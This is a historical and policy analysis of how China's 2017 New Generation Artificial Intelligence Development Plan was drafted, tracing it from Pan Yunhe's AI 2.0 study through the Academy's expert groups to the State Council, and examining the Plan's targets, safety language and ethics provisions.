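# Who drafted China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan

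## Pan Yunhe and the idea of AI 2.0, to the end of 2016

According to the official account, China's Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission and the Chinese Academy of Engineering drafted the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan under Vice-Premier Liu Yandong. The idea came from a group of senior engineers around the computer scientist Pan Yunhe. The group had worked since 2015 on a scheme they called AI 2.0.

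In the Plan (新一代人工智能发展规划), the State Council, China's cabinet, set the aim of making the country a leading centre of artificial intelligence by 2030. The Plan is State Council document No. 35 of 2017, dated 8 July and published on 20 July.

The State Council, headed by the premier, approves a national plan of this kind and issues it in its own name, which obliges ministries and provincial governments to act on it. Ministries write drafts and later run the programmes. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the drafting of the Plan, working with the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the economic planning ministry, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state academy of elected senior engineers that advises the government. An academician is an elected member of this academy or of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Academicians have no power to decide policy, but the title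 gives them influence as policy advisers.

Much of the Academy's advice takes the form of large collective studies. From July 2016, for example, the Academy, the industry ministry and other bodies organised several hundred academicians and experts to develop a strategy for intelligent manufacturing, according to the Academy's then president, Zhou Ji, in *走向新一代智能制造* (2018). Ministries can also commission such studies. In 2016 the Ministry of Science and Technology asked the Academy to draw up a strategy for leadership in AI by 2030, according to Fudan University's *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016). The Academy's members therefore proposed a programme, and the Academy then helped to write the government's text.

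### From computer-aided design to AI 2.0

Pan, a native of Hangzhou, graduated in architecture from Tongji University in Shanghai in 1970. In 1978 he won one of five places in Zhejiang University's first intake of graduate students in artificial intelligence. He recalls in the People's Daily article *什么？1978年，就有“人工智能专业”了？* (2026) that hardly anyone outside the field had heard of it then. In 1991 Qian Xuesen, the elder statesman of China's rocket programme, sent him a three-page letter of praise. Qian wrote that computers could only calculate and that Pan had found the way to break through, which was to add thinking in images to logical reasoning. Qian himself thought people and machines should work together, with people leading. Much the same idea appears 25 years later among the research directions of AI 2.0, although Pan does not cite Qian there.

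Pan was head of the university's computer science department and vice-president before serving as its president from 1995 to 2006. He became an academician in 1997 and was executive vice-president of the Academy from 2006 to 2014, according to the University of Macau's *Speaker Profile*. That post carried the rank of full minister, according to City University of Hong Kong's *潘雲鶴院士*. He had left it before work on AI 2.0 began, so he pressed the idea as a former executive vice-president.

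AI 2.0 drew on Pan's earlier research on cross-media computing and intelligent cities. Cross-media computing tries to make a machine connect the meaning of text, pictures, sound and video instead of handling each separately; Pan co-wrote a 2008 paper on searching across such media. In an intelligent city, sensors and networks supply data for running transport, energy and other services. The Computer History Museum's *Yunhe Pan* lists smart cities among his research projects, and cross-media intelligence and AI 2.0 among the concepts he originated.

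The early dates come from an insider, Wu Fei, a Zhejiang University computer scientist who has published with Pan. Wu (2019), in *交叉汇聚推动人工智能创新发展*, reports that Pan discussed AI 2.0 in July 2015 with Zhou Ji and with Xu Kuangdi, a former president of the Academy and, before that, mayor of Shanghai. On 21 December 2015 the Academy approved a major consulting project on a Chinese AI 2.0 strategy, with Pan in charge, and the project held its opening meeting in Beijing on 22 March 2016. The group submitted its proposal to the leadership in mid-May according to Wu, but in July according to the official account.

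Pan led the study group on big data himself. Li Wei of Beihang University led the one on crowd intelligence, Gao Wen of Peking University cross-media intelligence, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University human-machine intelligence, and Wu Cheng of Tsinghua University autonomous systems. Li Bohu of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation led a sixth group, on applications. All the heads and deputy heads in Wu's list came from universities, research institutes or state bodies, and none from Baidu, Alibaba or Tencent, the internet companies that then led commercial AI in China.

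### Why the old AI failed, in Pan's telling

Pan (2016) set out the idea publicly in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, a five-page article in the Academy's journal *Engineering*, dated December 2016. The article appeared after the proposal had gone to the leadership, so it is better evidence of what the group thought than of what persuaded anyone in government.

Pan starts from three setbacks. In a report published in Britain in 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill concluded that the study of automata and of the central nervous system was worthwhile but had produced disappointing results, and that work on robots was not worth continuing. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began its "fifth-generation computer", a machine with 1,000 processing units that was meant to draw inferences from stored knowledge and to listen and speak. The project took ten years and 850 million dollars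 and produced no breakthrough. The third setback was Cyc, a project begun in 1984 to write down all human common sense by hand as an encyclopedia for machines. (Pan places it at Stanford University, but it was based at MCC, a research consortium in Texas.) Search engines and internet data overtook it, and by the end of the 1990s it was in decline.

Pan concludes from Japan's failure that software and new ideas should drive AI, with hardware in support, and from Cyc's failure that machines should acquire knowledge from their surroundings automatically. He argues that AI failed all three times because it did not fit the changing "information environment", meaning the networks, devices and data around it. In his view, research and the information environment both drive AI forward, but the environment is always the stronger influence.

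Cyc supports this claim well. The other two cases support it less clearly, since Pan says of the Lighthill report only that AI was still in its infancy, and he discusses the Japanese project in terms of hardware and software. But the rest of the argument depends on the claim. If the environment determines how AI develops, and it has just changed, then a new kind of AI is due, and a country with a great many phones, sensors and growing cities is well placed to develop it.

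The change Pan has in mind is a move from two spaces to three. The world used to consist of physical things and human society. Now there is also cyberspace, where sensors and networks deposit a running record of the other two, and a machine can learn about streets, factories and people from that record. Four outside forces follow:

- Phones, wearable devices, connected vehicles and city sensors have spread, and they gather information about people's needs and knowledge all the time.
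- Demand for AI now comes from business, medicine, transport and city government, where once academic curiosity drove the research.
- The goal has moved away from imitating a human mind in a computer, towards systems that join people with machines, crowds with networks, or whole cities with their data.
- The data themselves have changed in amount and in kind, and methods that learn from data gain accordingly.

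The first and last overlap a good deal. The third is the most distinctive because it replaces the field's founding ambition, as Pan describes it, with cooperation.

### The five directions

Big-data intelligence turns large amounts of data into knowledge, and that knowledge into intelligent action. Pan's example is software from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that controls 120 variables in a Google data centre, including fans, cooling and windows. He says it improved power efficiency by 15% and saved hundreds of billions of dollars. The savings figure cannot be right, because Google's entire revenue in 2016 was about $90 billion. He acknowledges that deep learning, the method behind most such systems, produces models that are hard to explain and hard to transfer to new tasks.

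In internet crowd intelligence, a network organises large numbers of people to solve problems, in ways that range from simply dividing up tasks to forming communities that work out problems together. In the online game EyeWire, 165,000 volunteers from 145 countries coloured in images of nerve cells, helping researchers trace how a mammal's retina detects motion.

Cross-media intelligence is the strand that comes from Pan's own earlier research. In it, a machine combines sight, sound and language and reasons over them together, as people do. One example is a program that generates written descriptions of videos.

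In human-machine hybrid-augmented intelligence, person and machine form a single system that does more than either could alone, which Pan shortens to "1 + 1 > 2". One of his examples is surgery in which doctor and machine work together. Here he also says that machines may surpass people in specialised fields, but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within the next 60 years. In late 2026 that forecast looks much too slow, because AI agents now carry research from hypothesis to conclusion. Wang (2026), in *知名院士，发出警醒*, describes this as a change from assisting tool to active discoverer. The forecast supported Pan's argument in 2016, since if general machine intelligence was two generations off, it made sense to fund work on joining machines to people. Pan has since turned to general models himself. GMT8 Press' *Pan Yunhe* (2025) reports him suggesting that developers train mature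 specialised models together into a general one, much as people become specialists before they become generalists.

The fifth direction, autonomous intelligent systems, covers machines that act by themselves in the physical world. Pan thinks robotics spent too long copying animals. He writes that the US military went back to unmanned combat vehicles after trials of a four-legged "mechanical mule", and that driverless vehicles and aircraft have advanced much faster than robots modeled on living bodies. He considers autonomous systems especially important for Chinese manufacturing.

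Pan bases his case for acting in China on demand. More than 330 Chinese cities were building intelligent-city systems, a market he puts at over 80 billion yuan, and sales of industrial robots had risen 54% in 2014, to 56,000. The article gives no budget, target year or body to run a programme. It cites Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race, but none of the five directions is research on safety. It comes closest at the end, where it suggests that scientists and think tanks from different countries cooperate to develop the technology appropriately. Anything more definite in the Plan on targets or safety must have come from elsewhere, whether from the group's unpublished papers or from other drafters.

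The term soon became the one the government would use. In his 2017 editorial *Special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0*, Pan refers to "Next-generation AI, namely AI 2.0" and promises systems that are more explainable, robust, open and general.

### Other calls for a plan in 2016

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. The match set off an argument in China about whether machines would overtake people. Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, wrote in Deng (2016), *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议*, that public attention to AI in April was unprecedented, with much alarming talk of superintelligence and human extinction. Pan's group cannot have got its idea from AlphaGo, because the Academy had approved the study about eleven weeks before the match. But the match may well have made officials more willing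 to listen when the study opened, a week after the last game.

Deng wanted a "top-level design" from the state, meaning central planning. Deng thought that Chinese research was scattered and repetitive, and that researchers chased grants and titles. But Deng also believed that the country was not a technological generation behind the United States and had a short window in which to overtake it. Deng's remedy was to build Chinese counterparts of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and of the Los Alamos National Laboratory, with the resolve that China had once put into its atomic bomb and first satellite. Similarly, at the annual political meetings in Beijing that March, Baidu's chairman Li Yanhong and Liu Qingfeng, chairman of the speech-recognition company iFlytek, both urged the government to make AI a national strategy.

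Zhu (2016), in *“弱人工智能+”时代来了*, reports that in April the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments were already hurrying to finish their own three-year AI scheme under "Internet Plus", the policy of spreading internet technology through the economy. They issued it in May. The scheme covered a much shorter period than the programme to 2030 that came out of the Academy's work, but it meant that one of the Plan's later drafters had already worked on AI. Tang (2020), in *浅谈人工智能的下一个十年*, recounts that the State Council's science and technology plan for 2016 to 2020 also named AI as a main direction for new information technology, and that the US government published two AI strategy reports in 2016.

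The call closest to Pan's came from Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and a vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. On 26 August 2016 Tan told a conference in Beijing that China should have a plan for AI research and development over the next decade or longer. Tan said the country could have a world-leading AI industry by 2025 if it had its own system of innovation, covering basic theory, core technology and equipment, according to Xinhua's *Expert Calls for Long-term Blueprint for China's AI Industry* (2016). Pan's group had already submitted its proposal by then, so Tan's speech is evidence of how widely senior scientists wanted a long-term plan, but little evidence of where the Plan began. Pan's group was better placed because its study was already under way inside the Chinese Academy of Engineering when AlphaGo made the subject popular, and one serving and one former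 president of that academy were involved in the discussions from the start.

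## From the academicians' proposal to the State Council's approval, July 2016 to July 2017

The fullest official account of the drafting comes from Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, who briefed reporters on 21 July 2017, the day after the Plan came out. According to the transcript from the State Council Information Office (2017), Li said the process began in July 2016, when Xu Kuangdi and a group of other academicians proposed a major national programme of AI research. The leadership quickly accepted the proposal and decided on both a development plan and a major AI project, an accompanying state research programme. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the other two drafting bodies then wrote the Plan with further departments, under the direct leadership of Vice-Premier Liu Yandong. Several hundred experts took part, including academicians, university researchers and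 AI specialists from companies. The Politburo Standing Committee, the small group of leaders at the top of the Communist Party, and an executive meeting of the State Council both approved the text.

Li spoke for the ministry that led the drafting, so he had an interest in how the story was told. He also gave no dates between the proposal and publication. Documents from 2016 and early 2017 supply a few of those dates and support much of his account.

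### The people in the official account

Li named Xu Kuangdi and did not mention Pan Yunhe. Xu, a metallurgist who had been Academy president and mayor of Shanghai, had discussed AI 2.0 with Pan in July 2015. In his 2016 article, Pan thanks Xu and Zhou Ji, the Academy's president, and says the work would not have been completed without them. The most likely explanation is that Pan supplied the idea and ran the study, while Xu, who was much better known to the leadership, put his name at the head of the proposal, though no participant has described it in quite that way.

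Liu Yandong was a Politburo member and a vice-premier whose responsibilities included science and education. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) says she had little background in technology and relied on the government's science agencies for detailed policy. This slightly understates her background, since she studied chemical engineering at Tsinghua University, but she had spent her career in party work. Her "direct leadership" probably meant keeping the departments on task and settling disputes between them. Li did not mention any passage that Liu wrote or changed.

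Two Ministry officials sat beside Li at the briefing. Xu Jing (许倞), who directed the department of innovation and development, told reporters that the Plan's stages fitted the national strategy for innovation. Qin Yong, who directed the department for high technology and its industrial use, explained the design of the major AI project. Both men probably worked on the text, given their posts, but the transcript records only their answers that morning.

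Li said that Xi Jinping, who ranked above them all, had issued several written instructions urging the country to seize the lead in AI, but Li did not say when.

### The Academy's expert groups

The leadership seems to have moved fast. On 1 September 2016, at most two months after the July proposal, the Academy held a meeting to found an expert committee and discuss planning for AI 2.0. Fudan University published a notice because one of its deans, Feng Jianfeng, had joined. According to the notice, the leadership had already approved the idea, and the Ministry's commission for a strategy to 2030 was in place. Pan's project, which had begun as the Academy's own study, was now work for the government.

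The experts planned to approach the strategy from six directions, the same six as Pan's original study groups, under slightly different names. Feng ran an institute for brain-inspired intelligence, the attempt to build computers on principles taken from the brain. That field had no group of its own, so he joined the big-data group.

Pan's 2016 article gives some idea of who did the thinking. He thanks eight people for conversations about it: Li Wei, Gao Wen, Zheng Nanning, Wu Cheng, Li Bohu, Chen Zuoning, Chen Chun and Zhuang Yueting. The first five headed the study groups that Pan did not. He also thanks Li Renhan, Wu Fei and Tang Siliang for data. Li Renhan worked at the Academy, and Pan thanks him again in the January 2017 AI 2.0 special issue of *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, a journal Pan edited.

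That issue opened with six review papers, which must have been written in 2016, while the groups were at work. The table matches each paper with the group it probably came from. The matches are inferred from subjects and names, since Pan does not mention the groups in the editorial.

| Subject of the review | First three authors | Probable expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Turning big data into knowledge | Zhuang Yueting, Wu Fei, Chen Chun | Big-data intelligence |
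| Crowd intelligence | Li Wei, Wu Wenjun, Wang Huaimin | Group intelligence |
| Cross-media analysis and reasoning | Peng Yuxin, Zhu Wenwu, Zhao Yao | Perception and cross-media reasoning |
| Sight, hearing and speech in machines | Tian Yonghong, Chen Xilin, Xiong Hongkai | Perception and cross-media reasoning |
| Unmanned autonomous systems | Zhang Tao, Li Qing, Zhang Changshui | Autonomous unmanned systems |
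| AI in manufacturing | Li Bohu, Hou Baocun, Yu Wentao | New applications |

Li Wei and Li Bohu each headed the corresponding group, and Pan, who headed the big-data group, was fourth author on the first paper. Gao Wen, who headed the cross-media group, was last author on both papers matched to it, and Wu Cheng was last author on the paper on unmanned systems. The January issue has no paper on hybrid intelligence, but Zheng Nanning, who headed that group, published a review of it later in the same volume. The head of each of the six groups was therefore also an author on a matching review.

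### A draft by June 2017

On 11 March 2017 the minister of science and technology, Wan Gang, said that the government was drafting an AI plan and would set up a special fund for basic research and core technology. He expected to release the plan soon after the annual session of parliament ended on 15 March, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to release national artificial intelligence development plan* (2017), but it took four more months. On 29 June Wan told the World Intelligence Congress in Tianjin that the draft was finished. He said it covered building AI capability, applying it, handling risks such as job losses, and working with other countries, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to set out artificial intelligence development plan up to 2030*. Pan spoke at the congress the same day about China's new generation of AI, according to Liu's *How does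 AI reshape the world?* (2017). The State Council's document is dated 8 July, nine days later.

Neither Wan nor Li explained why the Plan came later than Wan had expected. Bargaining between departments is an obvious possible cause, but the top leaders' busy schedules would explain the delay equally well.

The major AI project also seems to have reached its final form in these months. "Science and Technology Innovation 2030" is a set of long-term state research projects, 15 of which were named in the national five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. *Major science innovation projects set for this year* (Zhang, 2017) reported that Wan still spoke of 15 at his March press conference. In July Li Meng announced that the leadership had decided to add AI as the 16th and pointed out that the list had always been open to change. By Li's account, the leadership had agreed to a major AI project in 2016, so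 the later decision was probably about where to put it. Joining the list gave AI the same standing as quantum computing and brain science.

Li and Qin described the arrangement as "1+N". The "1" is the major AI project, which covers the basic theory and shared technology specific to new-generation AI. The "N" stands for related research that the state was already funding or planning, in fields such as cloud computing, robots, intelligent manufacturing, quantum communication and brain science. Local governments, companies and venture capital were to share the cost with the central government. Li said the state would do the core and long-term work and leave the rest to companies.

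### What the Plan took from AI 2.0

A reporter from state television asked Li Meng how "new generation" AI differed from the old kind. Li listed five changes, all of them Pan's. The table compares them with Pan's 2016 article and with the basic theories that the Plan sets out for research. The Plan's wording is taken from *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), which uses "swarm" where Pan's English has "crowd".

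| Pan, 2016 | Li Meng, July 2017 | Basic theories in the Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning that joins data with knowledge | From knowledge written in by hand to learning driven by big data | Big data intelligence |
| From separate handling of sight, sound and text to cross-media cognition, learning and inference | From separate handling of media to cross-media cognition, learning and reasoning | Cross-media sensing and computing |
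| From the intelligent machine to collaboration and fusion of people and machines | From the intelligent machine to collaboration and fusion of people, brains and machines | Hybrid and enhanced intelligence |
| From individual intelligence to crowds organised over the internet | From individual intelligence to crowds, using the internet and big data | Swarm intelligence |
| From robots to a wider class of autonomous systems | From humanlike robots to a wider class of autonomous systems | Autonomous coordination, control and decision-making |
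| | Brain-inspired intelligence, as a coming development | High-level machine learning; brain-inspired computing; quantum computing |

Li's remarks resemble Pan's article in more than the five headings. Pan wrote that AI 2.0 might read, manage and recombine human knowledge, and so make suggestions about daily life, production, resources and the environment. Li told reporters that new-generation AI could read, manage and reorganise human knowledge, and could make suggestions about the same four subjects. Both men described a stage unlike the field's first 60 years, and both said machines already rivalled people at recognition, control and prediction in some special areas. Li, or whoever prepared his notes, was working from Pan's article or from an Academy paper that the article drew on.

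Li differed from Pan on how quickly AI might advance. Pan thought machines were unlikely to surpass people in general intelligence within 60 years, whereas Li said the usual international estimate for AI close to human intelligence was around 2050.

Some details from the expert groups also seem to have reached the Plan. The review by Zhang Tao and colleagues covers unmanned road vehicles and aircraft, service robots, space robots, marine robots and unmanned workshops. The Plan's entry on autonomous systems technology lists cars and ships, then service, space, maritime and polar robots, then unmanned workshops. The review by Tian Yonghong and colleagues has "transhuman perception" in its title, and the Plan includes research on sensing beyond human visual ability. Either overlap alone might be chance, since these were common topics in 2016, but together with Li's answer they make it hard to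 doubt that the Academy's groups supplied much of the research chapter.

The Ministry of Science and Technology's guide to the first projects, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, follows the same scheme. It organises the major AI project around the five directions alone, with big data first and autonomous systems last.

The name also came from the researchers, according to Wang Zhigang, the Ministry's party secretary and a vice-minister. In an interview with the news agency Xinhua on 21 July, he repeated the Plan's opening description of the field almost word for word and added that the scientific community called this "new-generation AI". The Plan uses the term without attributing it to scientists.

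### What other hands added

Three of the Plan's eight basic theories are not among Pan's five directions: high-level machine learning, brain-inspired computing and quantum computing. Pan had at least touched on the first, which covers methods such as learning from unlabelled or scarce data. With the other two, the drafters seem to have tied AI to programmes that the Ministry already had, though no document records this. When Wan listed the state's major projects in March 2017, research on quantum computing and on the brain had already begun, and Qin later counted both in the "N" of "1+N". *2018 special issue on artificial intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2018) lists both among the theories in which the Plan seeks breakthroughs, but leaves out high-level machine learning.

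Outside the research chapter, the Plan goes well beyond AI 2.0. Its six main tasks cover the research system, the economy, society, national security, infrastructure and the major AI project. The tasks on the economy and society had a starting point in Pan's writing on smart factories, cities and medicine. The Plan turns his examples into a list of industries for the state to build up, from AI software to self-driving vehicles.

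The Plan calls for civilian and military researchers to share results and research platforms, but Pan's article mentions the military only in an aside about an American walking robot. Social governance, the official term for keeping public order and managing society, is also nearly absent from the article, which comes closest when it names "intelligent security" as a use for cross-media research. In the Plan, the State Council expects AI to detect changes in the thinking and mood of groups promptly, and calls it irreplaceable for maintaining social stability. The Plan's passages on both subjects probably came from departments other than the Academy, but the published record does not show which.

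### Whose interests drove it

According to Li Meng, scientists proposed the Plan, leaders decided on it, and the Ministry of Science and Technology organised the work. Within two weeks of the Plan's release, the group that translated it into English offered other readings in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). In the second part, Paul Triolo of the consultancy Eurasia Group and Graham Webster of Yale Law School argue that a "waning" Ministry drove the Plan to stay relevant. They point out that the text links AI to nearly every other notable science programme. It also gives the leading role to a high-level group on science reform rather than to the sometimes competing group that ran internet policy, and it places a new office for carrying out the Plan inside the Ministry.

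All of this is in the Plan and benefited the Ministry, but it is weak evidence that the Ministry initiated the Plan. The Academy approved Pan's study in December 2015, and the Ministry's first documented step, the commission of 2016, came after the leadership had agreed. Triolo and Webster also give no evidence that the Ministry was in decline. New America's essay, which Triolo co-wrote seven months later, gives a simpler explanation for the Ministry's role. The Ministry had run the 863 and 973 programmes, the state's main schemes for applied and basic research, and it controlled most of the central government's research money. It was still a small ministry that had "asserted itself" in AI, so a milder charge of self-interest is still plausible. But the essay rates the National Development and Reform Commission as equally influential, because the Commission could quickly subsidise AI companies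 and had a say in foreign investment. The Ministry could hardly have written a national plan for its own benefit over the Commission's objections.

Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre, who wrote the first part of the brief, was struck by how much the Plan tries to do and compares it to a list for Santa Claus. He thinks several passages are there only to placate other agencies in a system that requires consensus. He does not identify them, but a good candidate is the sentence on China's existing strengths, where the drafters credit the national key research programme and then the Commission's own three-year "Internet Plus" scheme. The line about military use at the end of the paragraph on research platforms seems to be another. Creemers's explanation fits the additions to AI 2.0 better than Triolo and Webster's does, because a ministry pursuing only its own interests had little reason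 to bring in defence and public order.

Elsa Kania, who wrote the third part, stresses the leadership's view of AI as a contest between countries. Li Meng denied at the briefing that the Plan was meant to challenge anyone. The Plan's opening pages support Kania's reading, since the State Council describes AI there as a new focus of international competition and wants China to seize the initiative. This sense of competition may be why a research plan went to the Politburo Standing Committee. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government told The New York Times that the AlphaGo matches also played a part, Quartz reported in July 2017. That is plausible for the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, but the Chinese champion Ke Jie lost only in May 2017, too late to have prompted a plan that was already in draft.

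Companies also wanted a plan, and the heads of Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi and the carmaker Geely lobbied for state support during the parliamentary session of March 2017. The decision to have a plan was by then at least six months old, so they could have influenced only its contents. Li said that company experts had taken part but named none. When asked about Google and Amazon, he said that the drafters had studied the large foreign companies and learned above all how much those companies would pay for talent.

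### What the participants have written since

Later recollections add little. In *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2020), Wu, Lu and colleagues describe themselves as experts involved in "various stages" of the Plan. The group, which includes Wu Fei and Pan, acknowledges the Academy's AI 2.0 project and dates the Plan from 2015 to 2030, which makes sense only if the Plan began with the Academy's study. But according to Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China’s New Generation of AI*, the authors came from 12 institutions, including ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and the delivery company Meituan. Some of them may have joined only after the Plan was written, to help carry it out.

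The strongest claim for Pan's role is in the publisher's description of him in *Research on the Fundamentals and Applications of the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, a book that came out of the AI 2.0 project. It credits him with proposing and leading that project, with a "pivotal role in drafting" the Plan, and with pressing for AI to join the 2030 projects. Publishers' biographies tend to flatter their subjects, and this one does not specify what he drafted. In his January 2018 editorial, Pan attributes the Plan to the Chinese government and claims no part in it. Neither he nor Wu has said who wrote any of the chapters, and the officials at the briefing did not say who added the passages on defence and public order.

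## What the Plan says: targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, safety and ethics

The Plan's six chapters cover, in order, China's position, targets, tasks, funding, supporting measures and the bodies that were to carry out the Plan. The targets come in three steps. The table follows the Chinese text, which is clearer in places than the translation by Creemers and colleagues.

| Date | Technical goal | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws, ethical norms and safety assessment |
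|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Technology and applications in step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some fields |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety |
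| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications lead the world overall | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | A more complete system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies |

The Plan also aims to make China a world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Creemers and colleagues translate this as "the world's primary AI innovation center", and the OECD's *National New Generation AI Plan*, an entry in a database of national AI policies, also uses "primary". But the adjective 主要 can mean "major" as well as "main", and Chinese has no articles to distinguish "a" from "the", so the State Council may have wanted China to be first or only among the leaders.

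Pan's influence shows in the technical goals. The drafters list all five directions of AI 2.0 as areas for progress in the 2020 goals. In the 2030 goals they keep crowd, hybrid and autonomous intelligence, add brain-inspired intelligence, and leave out big data and cross-media work. They presumably expected those two to mature sooner.

### Which targets can be measured

The Plan's only numerical targets are in yuan. At the exchange rate of July 2017, the core AI industry was to reach about 22 billion dollars in 2020 and 148 billion in 2030, growing by 20% or slightly more each year. Related industries were to grow by 38% a year from 2020 to 2025 but by only 15% a year after that, a slowdown the drafters do not explain.

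Even these figures are imprecise, because the Plan defines neither category and gives no figure for the size of the industry in 2017. Its list of "emerging" AI industries includes smartphones, smart watches and sensors for connected devices, so a statistician could count much of the electronics industry as core or leave it out. At the July 2017 briefing, Li Meng sorted the industries into three layers (new AI businesses, traditional industries that AI would upgrade, and "intelligent enterprises") but did not say which of them counted towards which target.

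Whether China met the remaining goals is a matter of judgement. No index defines "world-leading", and the Plan gives no figure for the "number of" leading companies China was to cultivate by 2020. The AI industry was also to enter the first rank internationally in competitiveness by then. According to the State Council Information Office's transcript, Li told reporters that China already belonged to the world's first echelon in AI. He was speaking of the country's AI in general, but his view implied that little remained to be done to meet the competitiveness goal.

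The Plan's goals for law and ethics grow firmer at each stage. For 2020, the State Council wanted norms and regulations only in some fields. For 2025, it wanted a whole system without that limit, including laws (法律), which in the strict sense only the national legislature can pass. It also wanted the country to be able to assess AI's safety and keep AI under control. By 2030, the system was to be "more complete". *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by the German China research institute MERICS, describes the 2030 goal as a "comprehensive" system, which is a stronger term than the comparative in the Chinese text.

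A single ethics code could satisfy the 2020 goal, and almost any new rule after 2025 could satisfy the 2030 goal. The 2025 goal is somewhat easier to check because anyone can see whether the legislature has passed a law on AI. However, the Plan does not require one general law. The Plan requires annual and mid-term evaluations of progress, but the OECD's entry, last updated in April 2023, records no evaluation and no known budget.

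### "Safe, reliable and controllable"

A paragraph in the Plan's first chapter covers the uncertainties of AI. In it, the State Council calls AI a disruptive technology that may change the structure of employment, upset law and social ethics, invade personal privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The State Council ends the paragraph by saying it wants the country to look ahead, prevent harm, restrain where necessary and reduce risk as far as possible, so that AI development is safe, reliable and controllable (安全、可靠、可控).

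The paragraph does not assign this to anyone or define any of the three adjectives. "Controllable" might mean that a machine obeys its operator, that officials can manage the effects on society, or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers. Chinese bank regulators used a similar phrase in roughly the third sense in 2014, when they told banks to buy "secure and controllable" computer equipment. But the four risks listed just before the word in the Plan suggest the second sense, because they are all effects on society or on relations between states. The list does not include machines failing or their makers losing the ability to stop them.

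The first adjective is harder still, because 安全 covers both "safety" and "security". It appears in the Plan's terms for national security, public safety, food safety and cybersecurity, and in its passages on testing algorithms. Creemers and colleagues translate it as "safe" in this phrase and as "security" in the heading of the section on supervision. Both translations are fair, but they make one Chinese concept look like two. An official could meet a demand for 安全 by testing whether a driverless car avoids accidents, protecting its software from hackers, or checking whether its maps reveal state secrets.

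### Laws, regulations and ethical norms

The fifth chapter, on supporting measures, opens with a section whose heading calls for laws and ethical norms "that promote the development of AI". The drafters keep to that purpose throughout. They want safety rules soon for driverless vehicles and service robots, the fields they consider closest to wide use, to lay a legal foundation for applying new technology quickly.

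The section calls for research into civil and criminal liability when AI is involved, and into privacy, property and the secure use of information. It also calls for a system to trace harms to their source and hold a person or company responsible, but does not specify what records this would require or who would keep them. The drafters also want to settle who the "legal subject" of AI is and what rights, duties and responsibilities it has. A legal subject is anyone who can hold rights and owe duties in law. Here it might be the developer, the owner, the user or, on a literal reading, the machine.

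Creemers and colleagues obscure this passage in their translation. They render "legal subject" as "the main body of AI", and turn a code of conduct for the people who develop and design AI products into a code for the products and their design. They also lose the word "ethics" in three other places, twice by writing "theories" or "theoretical" for 伦理 (ethics), which looks similar to 理论 (theory).

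Even in Chinese, most of the ethical content is a list of things to be worked out. The drafters want a code for developers but state no principle for it. They also want a "multi-level" structure for moral judgement, an ethical framework for cooperation between people and machines, assessments of AI's possible harms and benefits, and solutions for emergencies in complex situations. The Plan does not specify whether the structure for moral judgement is meant for people or machines.

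The Plan calls for China to take an active part in the global governance of AI and to deepen cooperation on laws and international rules. It proposes joint research on shared problems, namely safety supervision and "robot alienation" (机器人异化). In Marxist philosophy, alienation is the process by which something people have made becomes a hostile power over them. The term is the closest the Plan comes to raising the possibility of people losing control of AI, and the drafters do not explain it. They also do not name a forum or treaty for the cooperation. Elsewhere they propose an international AI organisation, but its purpose would be to set technical standards.

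Chinese official prose often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and this section hardly ever says who is to act. The sixth chapter names some of the bodies responsible. The high-level group on science reform is to promote AI laws and regulations and supervise the ministries, the Promotion Office is to move the work forward, and the Strategic Advisory Committee is to advise on major decisions. Later documents are to divide the tasks among departments and set deadlines. The chapter does not mention the legislature, the justice ministry or the internet regulator, all of which would have a part in making AI laws and regulations.

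### Supervision and evaluation

A separate section of the fifth chapter covers supervision. There the Plan first calls for research on how AI affects national security and the protection of secrets, and then for a protective system covering people, technology, equipment and management. It also calls for an early-warning mechanism for AI 安全, but doesn't specify whether this should watch for accidents, attacks or political threats.

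The Plan calls for attention to employment in the near term and to social ethics in the long term. It also proposes an open and transparent system of supervision with two tiers, in which designers answer for what they design and officials monitor how others use it. Together the tiers should cover every stage from algorithm to product to application. Companies should discipline themselves, and penalties should be heavier for abusing data, invading privacy and acting immorally.

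The technical part is more concrete. It calls for safety certification, a testing platform for many fields, and tests and indicators covering an AI system's complexity, risk, uncertainty, explainability and possible economic effects. The research chapter adds standard test data and tools for assessing the safety of algorithms and platforms, and research on explainable machine learning. The Plan goes further here than Pan's 2016 article.

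But this section does not set out what companies must do. It gives no threshold for unacceptable risk, no penalty amounts and no named regulator. The drafters do not say whether certification would be compulsory, or whether products would need it before sale. They seem to have wanted a regulatory system like the one for other industrial products, and left its design for later.

### Police and military uses

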